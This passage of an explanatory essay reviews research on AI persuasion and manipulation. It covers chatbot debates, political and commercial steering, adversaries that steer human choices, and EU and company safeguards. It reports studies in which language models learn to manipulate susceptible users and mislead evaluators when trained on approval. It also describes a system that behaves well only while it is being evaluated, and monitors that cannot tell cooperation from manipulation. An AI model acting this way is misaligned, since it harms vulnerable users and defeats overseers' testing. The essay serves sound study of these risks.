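| 78% | 3.12 | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| 85% | 3.40 | 2.87 | 1.88 |

The defender loses the same amount under the equilibrium schedule whoever attacks, just as Ben's poker strategy earned the same however often Anna folded her Queen. Knowing that the attacker makes random errors helps the defender very little here, and a defender who overestimates those errors does worse than at equilibrium. Knowing that attackers are drawn to valuable targets helps far more, because that error is always in the same direction. If the defender is wrong about this and the attacker chooses well, the 85% schedule loses 0.54 more than equilibrium play.

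Some researchers assume less about the opponent because a model of human behaviour can be wrong. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey of the field, describes an algorithm called MATCH that uses no such model and instead limits how much the defender can lose when an attacker departs from the best choice. The survey calls MATCH "the best algorithm up to 2013", so for a time a cautious strategy did better than strategies built on fitted models of people. That wording in a 2016 survey implies that MATCH later lost this position.

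Choosing the model is also difficult. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) lists several models of how people depart from the best choice, each supported by psychological experiments, and finds no consensus on which fits people best. It proposes learning the pattern from an attacker's past behaviour, which requires repeated encounters with the same attacker.

*Beyond Best Response* (2026) studies a defender who deceives attackers on a computer network. It uses quantal response to model an attacker who sometimes errs. The resulting strategies held up better than those designed for a perfectly rational attacker across many kinds of mistaken assumption about the attacker. The rationality parameter came from studies of physical security, not from data on hackers, so even a roughly chosen population model was useful.

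These models describe attackers in general. A ranger who finds a snare seldom knows who set it, so patrol planners have little chance to model an individual attacker. Patrol planning does show that a model of people in general can be useful when their errors are systematic, and that the defender needs some protection in case the model is wrong.

### When is an individual model worth building?

The case for individual models is strongest in repeated play against a few known opponents with a lot at stake. Repetition supplies data and brings back familiar situations, where individual models of chess players had their greatest advantage. Fitting a model to a new player also no longer takes thousands of games. Carlson found that it starts to help after about 60 decisions, or roughly two games, though the gain at that point is tiny.

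It is more affordable to study each opponent closely when there are only a few, but the cost per person has fallen so far that the number of opponents matters less than it did. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. When they deleted 80% of each transcript at random, accuracy on the survey questions fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a much shorter interview might have worked nearly as well. The kind of data mattered more than the amount. A person's past openings help predict their next opening, but a life story did not help predict how they would divide money.

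High stakes make small advantages more valuable, but they also tend to attract stronger opponents. In chess, fitting models to individual top players improved accuracy only a little, while general knowledge of good play helped most with such players. A wrong model also does more harm when the stakes are high, as in the patrol example.

Two findings weaken the objection that people change. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' models performed about as well on games from a later month as on games from the training period, and the participants in the economic games were consistent over two weeks. But none of these people were losing because somebody had predicted them, and people who keep losing that way have a reason to change their habits.

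A sensible program starts from the population model, which limits the harm if its model of an individual is wrong. Carlson's system learns a generic player alongside the individual ones and uses the generic player for anyone it has no data on. In poker and similar games, the restricted Nash response offers similar protection, because a player can begin with low confidence in a model of the opponent and raise it as evidence accumulates. With either method, a program is no worse off for lacking a profile of a new opponent, and it can start to use one after a few meetings.

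## Does influence over people grow with knowledge of the individual?

The programs described so far mostly took people's habits as given and looked for the best reply to them. A salesperson or a political campaign instead tries to change what people believe or choose. Someone can know that a person opposes a policy without knowing which argument would change that person's mind, so predicting people better does not necessarily mean having more influence over them.

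Persuasion by reasons gives people evidence and arguments they can weigh for themselves, while manipulation deceives them or gets around their judgement. A doctor who tells a smoker the true risks is persuading, while one who invents a test result is manipulating, even if both want the smoker to quit. Most experiments measure how far people's opinions move after a conversation, whether true facts, false ones or pressure moved them, so their results don't separate manipulation from persuasion by reasons.

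Influence also lacks the structure that makes equilibrium play safe in two-player zero-sum games. One side's gain need not be the other's loss, since a customer may enjoy the book that a shop steers them towards. People can stop listening, and the influencer is trying to change their preferences, which a board game's rules fix in advance. The closest counterpart to a program that ignores its opponents is a skilled persuader who makes the same strong case to everybody. A population model adds knowledge of what tends to move people, and an individual model adds data about the person in the conversation.

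Personal data helps a campaign choose between arguments only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose a campaign has two arguments. If the first moves everybody by 10 points on a 100-point scale and the second moves everybody by 8, the campaign should always use the first, and personal data doesn't help. If instead the first moves half of the people by 14 points and the rest by 6, and the second does the reverse, either argument used on everybody averages 10 points, but a campaign that knows which half each person belongs to can average 14. Trials of personalisation help to show which case is closer to the truth.

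### Debating GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in short online debates. They randomly assigned each participant a human opponent or GPT-4, and gave some opponents basic sociodemographic data about the participant. They also chose topics that differed in how strongly people tend to feel about them.

Participants who debated GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a human (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). If a third of people would have moved towards a human opponent, about 48% would move towards GPT-4, though it could be anywhere from 39% to 57%.

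An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), with 820 participants, also reported the result for GPT-4 without personal data. GPT-4 did better than human opponents, but by a margin compatible with chance (p = 0.31). *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, took this to suggest that personalisation was crucial to GPT-4's success. The inference is weak because both p-values come from comparing GPT-4 with people, and one can be significant and the other not even if GPT-4 performs about equally well with and without personal data.

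### Personal data compared with other methods

A much larger set of trials compared the same kind of chatbot with and without personal data. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The researchers compared their ratings after the conversation with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

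The researchers tried personal data in three ways. The simplest was to include the person's initial rating and their explanation of it in the model's instructions. The second was to train models on past conversations together with these details and nine facts about the person, such as age and political party. The third was to give the same personal data to a reward model, a second network that predicts how much each possible reply will change the person's opinion.

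| Change to the persuader | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | +3.5 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a written message by it | +2.9 |
| Reward model picks the replies, open models | +2.3 |
| Instruction to provide information, instead of simply to persuade | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.6 |
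| Reward model picks the replies, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Personal data, average of all methods | +0.4 |

Personal data did increase persuasion, by 0.22 to 0.64 points (95% interval), but by no more than one point with any method. Models given only the basic instruction to persuade moved people by 8.3 points, so personal data added about a twentieth of that.

The reward model without personal data is a population model of how people respond to arguments. It learned from 56,283 conversations, in some of which people's opinions had changed. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The prediction used the conversation so far, so the system could respond to what a person had said without knowing anything else about them.

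The instruction to provide information worked by getting models to make more factual claims. With it, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. A chatbot can therefore mislead people effectively without any data about them, by presenting false claims as fact.

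### Better than human experts, without a personal file

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from overlapping researchers, is a harder test of general skill. It compared language models with human persuaders in text chats, from ordinary online workers to professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. The models were 5.9 points more persuasive than the canvassers and 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters, who had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours. None of the 275 persuaders tested in the first two studies did better than the models.

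The models' main advantage was speed. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

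Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Talking with a model also changed what people did. In the same project, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with a model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control chat, while talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 people took part in two studies. Most talked with a model about a real petition, while a control group of about a fifth talked with one about a neutral topic. Those who discussed the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely than the control group to sign it in the first study and 19.7 points in the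 second.

The petition trials are a reason not to rely too much on opinion ratings. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18, neither significant). Instructing the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The 0.4-point gain from personal data was measured in opinion ratings, so it may not hold for behaviour.

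The chatbot also gained most of its extra signatures from people who already supported the petition. A campaign that knows who already agrees could therefore choose whom to approach, even if it gives them all the same message. Trials that randomly assign people to chatbots don't measure the value of using personal data this way.

### Steering shoppers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closer to measuring manipulation, because the chatbot had a hidden aim. In the study, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a large catalogue, in which a random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. The last column shows how accurately participants could name the promoted books afterwards, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

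| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

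The chatbots tailored their descriptions to the reader far more often for sponsored books than for others. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this tailoring. However, sponsored choices were more strongly associated with casting doubt on the other books and describing those books flatly, and neither tactic requires knowledge of the reader. The chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these associations don't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

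Most participants didn't regret their choice. They could give up their book for $1, and those persuaded by a chatbot kept theirs about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. A hidden sponsor can therefore get around people's judgement and still leave most of them satisfied.

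### Chatbots that remember

Longer relationships give a system more time to learn about someone. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a long questionnaire, and the third's received no personal information. The chatbots were there to give advice, not to persuade people of a position.

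People noticed the personalisation, but it made little difference to the chatbot's influence on them. Over the five days, people in all three groups grew closer to the chatbot at about the same rate. In a final task that tested over-reliance, the personalised groups accepted no more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions than the others did. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but the researchers did not correct this result for the number of comparisons they made. They designed the trial to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

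After the first conversation, both personalised groups reported being less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. But on the first day, the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember and differed from the control only in its instructions to personalise. At least in that group, the instructions must have caused the drop.

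Tailoring also made an assistant less persuasive in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). The 407 participants read about a fictional city's flood barrier and an expert recommendation to set aside money for its risks. An assistant then argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. It told some participants that it would explain things in terms of their job, studies or hobbies, and then drew analogies from them. The plain, neutral version persuaded people most. Adding either tailoring or a warm tone made the assistant less persuasive, and adding both made it about as persuasive as the plain version.

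### Why the results on personalisation differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments on political persuasion by Lin and colleagues that gave every participant personalised answers. A later analysis suggested that personalisation was the most effective strategy, but a fourth experiment added a group without it and found no significant difference. The review of persuasion research also mentions a chatbot that drew out personal details and used them in adverts. It made 13% more people report being influenced than a chatbot with no adverts, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the personal details from the effect of the adverts.

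The kind of data also matters. Teeny and Matz, cited by Yazan and colleagues, argue that there is no reason to expect a message based on someone's age or job to work better if the person doesn't care much about those traits. They recommend using personality or moral values. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than unmatched ones, including when measured by how much people were willing to pay. In the previous section, two hours of interviewing improved predictions of people's survey answers but not of their choices in games for money, so data that describes a person well may still not help influence them.

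A conversation also reveals personal information, so even a chatbot with no file on someone can read their objections and answer them. A file adds only what the person hasn't already revealed. A file may help more with a single written message, which gets no replies. This could explain why matched messages did well while personal data added little to the political conversations. The trials did not test this explanation, and conversations may also persuade better because they contain more arguments.

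Smaller studies produce more scattered results. The debate study's interval ranged from a modest advantage to a very large one. The political trials had over 80 times as many participants and provide the best available estimate of the effect of adding personal data to a chatbot that argues about politics.

### Steering choices with a learned model of people

The clearest evidence for population models as a source of influence comes from simple choices instead of arguments. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people in three tasks. In the first, a person repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might pay a small reward. The program had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, and its aim was to make people choose one of them, the target, as often as possible. The researchers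 proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using records of 484 people who had played without anyone trying to steer them.
2. They trained a second program, the adversary, to place rewards so that this network would choose the target.
3. The adversary then played against 157 new people. The network followed each person's choices and rewards, and the adversary used its updated state to place the next rewards.

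The new participants chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The adversary put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when they weren't. Someone with a 10% chance of choosing the other square on each of the 25 occasions when it holds a reward will see, on average, only 2.5 of those rewards. Every reward people saw was real, but the adversary manipulated them by giving the false impression that the target was rewarded more often.

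About two thirds of the adversary's steering beyond an even split depended on knowing how people learn. The researchers trained a second adversary against a standard learning algorithm instead of the model of human choices. In simulations with the human model, this second adversary achieved 58.1%, compared with 76.4% for the one trained on human data.

The adversary had no information about a new participant before the game and learned only from their choices during it, much like the Rock-Paper-Scissors program that adapted to each player. In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled when the rare shapes appeared but did not even receive the person's responses. The 139 new participants still made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This modest gain came entirely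 from the population model.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the person received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible gave generous returns at first, cut them once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than a partner that made random repayments. Another adversary, trained the same way to equalize earnings, left a smaller earnings gap between the two players than random repayments did.

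### Learning whom to manipulate

Dezfouli and colleagues gave their adversary the goal of steering people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a system can learn to manipulate users when it is trained only to please them. They took a small open model from Meta that already had safety training and trained it further on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

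In one setting, users asked for help with problems such as gambling or smoking. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage the habit in these users while still giving sound advice to nearly everyone else.

Suppose, as an invented example, that susceptible users rate harmful encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while other users rate them 3 and 7. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone sound advice gets an average rating of 6.96, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 3.12. Encouraging only the susceptible users gets 7.04. That is only 0.08 more than sound advice for everyone, but training favours whatever scores higher. If the model is unsure about a user, harmful encouragement has the higher expected rating when the user is more than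 50% likely to be susceptible.

In the main experiment, the model received short notes on each user, including character traits such as a tendency to follow advice without question. Further experiments changed what the model could learn about a user, and half of the users in them were susceptible.

| What distinguished susceptible users | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Only a favourite colour in the notes | To target users who liked red, faster than when the notes described their character |
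| No notes, but clear hints in the first message | To target them, also faster |
| No notes, and only faint hints | Little from one exchange, but to target them after two |
| Nothing at first, since both groups sent the same opening message | To give harmful replies to 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others |

In game-theoretic terms, the model learned two player types and a way to tell them apart, but had no detailed profile of any individual. A trivial detail was enough to identify the type when it happened to correlate with susceptibility. Otherwise, a second exchange could reveal it.

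Williams and colleagues designed these users to be susceptible, so the experiment shows what training can produce, not how often it happens with real people. They did not run it on real users, because of the cost and the ethical problems. They cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human approval learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Models usually know nothing about their evaluators, so that kind of deception has to work on people in general.

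The reward model of 2025 is a closer parallel, because it learned from real people's responses whether a reply would change their opinions. Giving it personal data added less than a point. Political arguments seem to work similarly on most people, whereas the simulated users fell into two groups that wanted opposite things. Personal knowledge helps more when people are divided like that, which may be more realistic for addiction, loneliness or debt than for tax policy. No trial described here tested this difference with real people.

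### General skill, population models and individual data

General skill is the best-supported source of influence over opinions, since the models beat expert persuaders by offering more information faster. A population model was enough to steer strangers' simple choices, and adapting to each person's moves during the game probably helped. CICERO also relied on a population model and the current conversation, although people were better than CICERO at changing each other's plans.

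The evidence on individual data is narrower. Adding demographic facts, stated opinions or a few days of memory to a capable chatbot produced small gains in some trials, no detectable gains in others, and losses in the rest. None of these trials gave a system a long record of how a particular person had responded to earlier attempts to influence them. In chess, records of a player's past games helped most in situations the player had faced many times. The closest equivalent here would be a record of which appeals had worked on someone, and its value is still unknown.

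## What follows for guarding against manipulation?

Which protection works against manipulation depends on where a system's influence comes from. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a chatbot personal data made it only 0.4 percentage points more persuasive, while using a newer model or instructing it to provide information had several times the effect. Keeping personal data from chatbots would therefore leave most of their influence intact.

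### Which safeguards reach which source of influence

Some systems have no model of people. Pluribus beat poker professionals without one, and its closest counterpart in persuasion is a chatbot that makes the same strong case to everyone. Other systems use a population model. The program by Dezfouli and colleagues, for example, learned from one group of people how to steer the choices of another. Systems with an individual model also use data about the particular person.

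| Source of influence | Limits on personal data and memory | Tests for persuasion and deception | Telling people it is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General competence | No effect | Measure it directly | Little use against better moves or more facts |
| Population model | Little effect, since anonymous records are enough | Measure it, if testers include the people most at risk | May reduce trust |
| Individual model | Remove the stored profile, but not what a person reveals in conversation | Measure it only if the system has a history with each person | May reduce trust |

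Privacy rules offer little protection against a population model because it doesn't matter whose data the model learned from. EU data protection law covers information about identified or identifiable people, as the European Commission notes in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices. Dezfouli and colleagues' model of human choices and Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model both learned from many people's pooled records, and removing the names would have barely changed the results.

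Limits on memory matter more for models of individual people. A chatbot that deletes each conversation can't keep a record of which appeals worked on someone, but it can still learn about them during a conversation. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to identify the susceptible ones after two exchanges, without notes on them. Data limits also affect whom a campaign contacts, which may matter more than what it says to them. In the petition trials, the chatbot gained most of its extra signatures from people who already agreed.

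A platform could guard against a model's general competence by limiting the length and pace of its replies. When Hackenburg and colleagues held language models to roughly the length and pace of human debaters, the models lost their lead over debaters who had practised against them. Such a limit would also annoy users who want long, quick answers. Checking the accuracy of claims seems a better remedy, because it targets deception and leaves honest persuasion alone.

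For population models, the most direct safeguard is to control what developers train a system to do. A system that learns from whether people changed their minds will learn to say whatever changes minds, whether or not it is true. But anyone can download an open model and train it this way. Choosing replies with a reward model also increased persuasiveness far more in open models than in commercial ones.

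### Testing for manipulation

A test can measure influence wherever it comes from. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, described nine studies by Google DeepMind with over 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. By harmful manipulation, the studies mean exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices. Each study had three phases:

1. The researchers measured participants' attitudes on a topic, such as an investment or a dietary supplement.
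2. They randomly assigned each person to a group without AI, a group whose AI model had no explicit instruction to manipulate, or a group whose model did.
3. They measured attitudes again, gave people a chance to act on them, and finally explained the study to them.

The researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the transcripts, which separates how often a model tries to manipulate from how often it succeeds. The counts help with a weakness of most persuasion trials, which don't show whether facts or pressure changed someone's mind. The models used the most tactics when instructed to manipulate. They were least effective on health, and success in one domain did not predict success in another, so a reassuring result about investments is poor evidence about medicine or voting. King also cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies may not predict behaviour outside them.

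An average can hide harm to a small group. In one of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, and the model treated nearly everyone else well. At that rate, a test with 20 randomly chosen users would have a 67% chance of including no susceptible users, and a test with 100 would have a 13% chance. Testers therefore need to seek out the people most at risk, which is ethically difficult with real people. King reports that Google DeepMind is exploring how to run ethical tests in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

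Tests of a single conversation also can't show what a system would do after months with the same person. Even a long test may not show this if the system behaves differently while being tested. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to recognise evaluations, stops its undesired behaviour during them, and resumes it afterwards.

### Does it help to tell people that they are dealing with an AI?

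Disclosing that an opponent is an AI protects people only if it changes how they respond, so it offers little protection against a system that wins through better moves. The poker professionals who played Pluribus knew which player it was and still lost.

Disclosure may matter more when a system depends on trust. CICERO's opponents in the 2022 league didn't know they were playing a program. In the later games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, players knew a program was taking part. They marked CICERO's messages as lies about twice as often as messages from people and took up its suggestions about half as often, though CICERO still won most of the games. These figures don't isolate the effect of disclosure, because CICERO also wrote differently from people, which may have made it less convincing.

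The e-book trial by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro randomly assigned some participants a warning, though it was about sponsorship. The warning and "Sponsored" labels together roughly doubled participants' accuracy in naming the promoted books. Persuasion led participants to choose sponsored books more often than they did with a chatbot that described the books neutrally, and the warning and labels removed only about a sixth of that increase.

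The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI. The Commission sees this as a way to reduce the risk of deception, but adds that deceptive techniques may still have significant effects on people who have been told they are dealing with an AI. A customer who knows that a shop assistant is an AI may still not know which books it is trying to sell. The e-book trial suggests that even revealing the assistant's aim offers only modest protection.

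### Should AI systems avoid modelling people?

A more radical protection is to build systems that never learn much about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) observed that much research on the safety of artificial general intelligence relies on models learned from what people say they want, what they do and what they approve of. They discussed several reasons to be cautious about such designs.

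The strongest reason is that a system that models people won't necessarily start to manipulate them, but its supervisors may be unable to tell if it does. If a system that designs new materials begins to reason about its supervisors' beliefs, that should alarm them. But a system that negotiates contracts has to reason about people's beliefs all the time, so it is much harder to tell whether its reasoning is honest or manipulative.

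Suppose a monitor can detect that a system is reasoning about people but not why, and that the system attempts manipulation in one task in 1,000. If the system otherwise reasons about people in only one task in 10,000, about 91% of the monitor's alarms will be for attempted manipulation. If the system reasons about people in every task, the monitor will sound an alarm every time, and only one alarm in 1,000 will be for attempted manipulation.

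Learning about people can also weaken the evidence that a system works well. People judge a design partly by whether it looks good to them, and a system that has learned what they approve of can produce designs that look good without being good. For example, the model that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings gave harmful advice to exactly the users who rated it highly.

The best objection comes from the game Diplomacy. DORA, which had no human data, did only about as well as the average participant. Diplodocus, which had a model of human play, scored twice as much, and the experts found it a better ally. A system that ignores what people expect can also harm them without manipulating anyone. The simulated drivers of Cornelisse and colleagues drove very fast until they were trained on a small amount of human data, after which they kept their distance and gave way.

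Avoiding human data doesn't prevent deception either. Pluribus learned to bluff through self-play alone, and DeepRole learned the same way to play Avalon, a game in which some players must hide which team they are on. But neither program could apply these skills outside its game, and the case for avoiding human models is mainly about far more general systems, so these examples are weak evidence against it.

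Keeping a system ignorant of people may weaken another safeguard, which is supervision of how the system reaches its answers. When supervisors give feedback on that process, the feedback teaches the system about people. Feedback on results alone can teach it much less, but supervisors then lose a check that many researchers consider essential.

How much a system needs to know about people depends largely on its task. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, does useful scientific work without modelling people, whereas a sales assistant can hardly avoid modelling them. Favouring AI for science and engineering over AI for sales and marketing would reduce the risk of manipulation without giving up models of people altogether.

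Another compromise would be to teach a system only the conventions it needs. The driving result is encouraging, because half an hour of recordings was enough to reduce at-fault collisions by two thirds. However, Diplodocus's supportive moves convinced the expert Markus Zijlstra that it was an ally shortly before it attacked him, even though it had learned only how people move their armies and nothing about conversation. The same knowledge of what people take for friendliness helps a system both cooperate and deceive.

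People who want to build AI systems without models of humans would have to show that such systems can do enough valuable work to matter, beyond narrow programs like AlphaFold. They would also have to show that these systems don't learn about people anyway through feedback, and that supervisors catch hidden manipulation more often in them than in equally capable systems that model people. Researchers could test the last claim by deliberately training manipulation into systems of both kinds and having inspectors look for it.

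Those who want AI systems to keep models of people would have to show that supervisors can tell when the systems use those models to cooperate and when they use them to manipulate. Counting tactics in transcripts, as Google DeepMind does, is a start, but it can't detect a friendly move made to prepare an attack. They would also have to show that cooperation needs as much knowledge of people as today's systems have. Language models already learn about people from vast amounts of text, so the practical choice is mostly what further training to give them and which tasks to use them for.

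### What the EU prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned two kinds of harmful influence. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses the AI system.
2. The system uses at least one of the three kinds of technique.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
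4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

This ban also covers manipulation that requires no knowledge of the individual. The Commission's examples include messages tailored to someone's personal data, but also background sounds or images that make users anxious, whoever they are. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission notes that a system may learn such techniques from its training data, or because manipulation earns good ratings from people during training, as happened with the simulated users of Williams and colleagues. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

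The main limit is the requirement of significant harm. The e-book chatbot that hid its intent may well have used a deceptive technique, but buying a sponsored novel is unlikely to count as significant harm. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are heavy. Consumer protection law and other laws still apply to such cases.

The second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely. These groups are the closest match to what game researchers would call player types. An offender can cause harm knowing only that a person belongs to a vulnerable group, without a profile of the individual.

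According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, complying with data protection law can help a company show that it complies with these bans. Such compliance is reasonable evidence about manipulation that relies on personal data, but weak evidence about a system that misleads everybody in the same way. The Act also exempts research before a product's release, so developers can study manipulative techniques in the laboratory.

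The EU also has a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, which helps developers of the most capable models show that they comply with the Act. It names harmful manipulation as one of four severe risks that signatories must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code mentions personalised targeting as one method among others, such as persuasion and deception, so knowledge of the individual is part of the danger but not necessary for it.

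### What companies track

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities for which it sets a threshold, called a Critical Capability Level. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in particular high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. The definition doesn't specify how the model does this, so a model that knows nothing about its users in advance could cross the threshold.

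The company calls this threshold exploratory. Before releasing a model that reaches it, the company must show that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It may consider whether competitors' models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. The company recommends only moderate security for the model itself, partly because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend against it. According to an independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

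The manipulation threshold is in the part of the framework on misuse, meaning people using a model to cause harm. But Williams and colleagues found that a model learned to manipulate without anyone asking it to. Google DeepMind covers some related risks under misalignment, but the threshold there concerns a model's ability to evade oversight.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion under its safety framework. The beta version treated it as one of four tracked risks, graded from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only capabilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The path to that harm must be plausible and measurable, and the harm must be new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or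 impossible to remedy.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and some of them do fit it badly. Trials can measure a ten-point change in people's opinions, but that is far from thousands of deaths. The effects also fade, as the follow-up to the comparison with expert persuaders showed, though a vote or payment made in the meantime may be irreversible. Persuasion may still meet the newness criterion, because OpenAI counts an existing harm as new if AI makes it possible at a much larger scale or lower cost.

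OpenAI said it would instead rely on banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigating misuse such as covert influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. The criteria for the decision concern only the scale and kind of harm, so it doesn't depend on whether a persuader knows the individual.

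OpenAI again addressed harmful manipulation in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in the EU and California. The framework describes the risk mainly in terms of election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which also need no knowledge of individuals. It sets risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation, which OpenAI considers better suited to monitoring after release than to testing beforehand.

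Monitoring can reveal an organised campaign that uses many accounts. It is less likely to reveal a chatbot that encourages one person's gambling, and a developer can't monitor a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. Trials with people before release, like those at Google DeepMind, could detect some of what monitoring misses.

OpenAI (2026) said when it published the new document that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.
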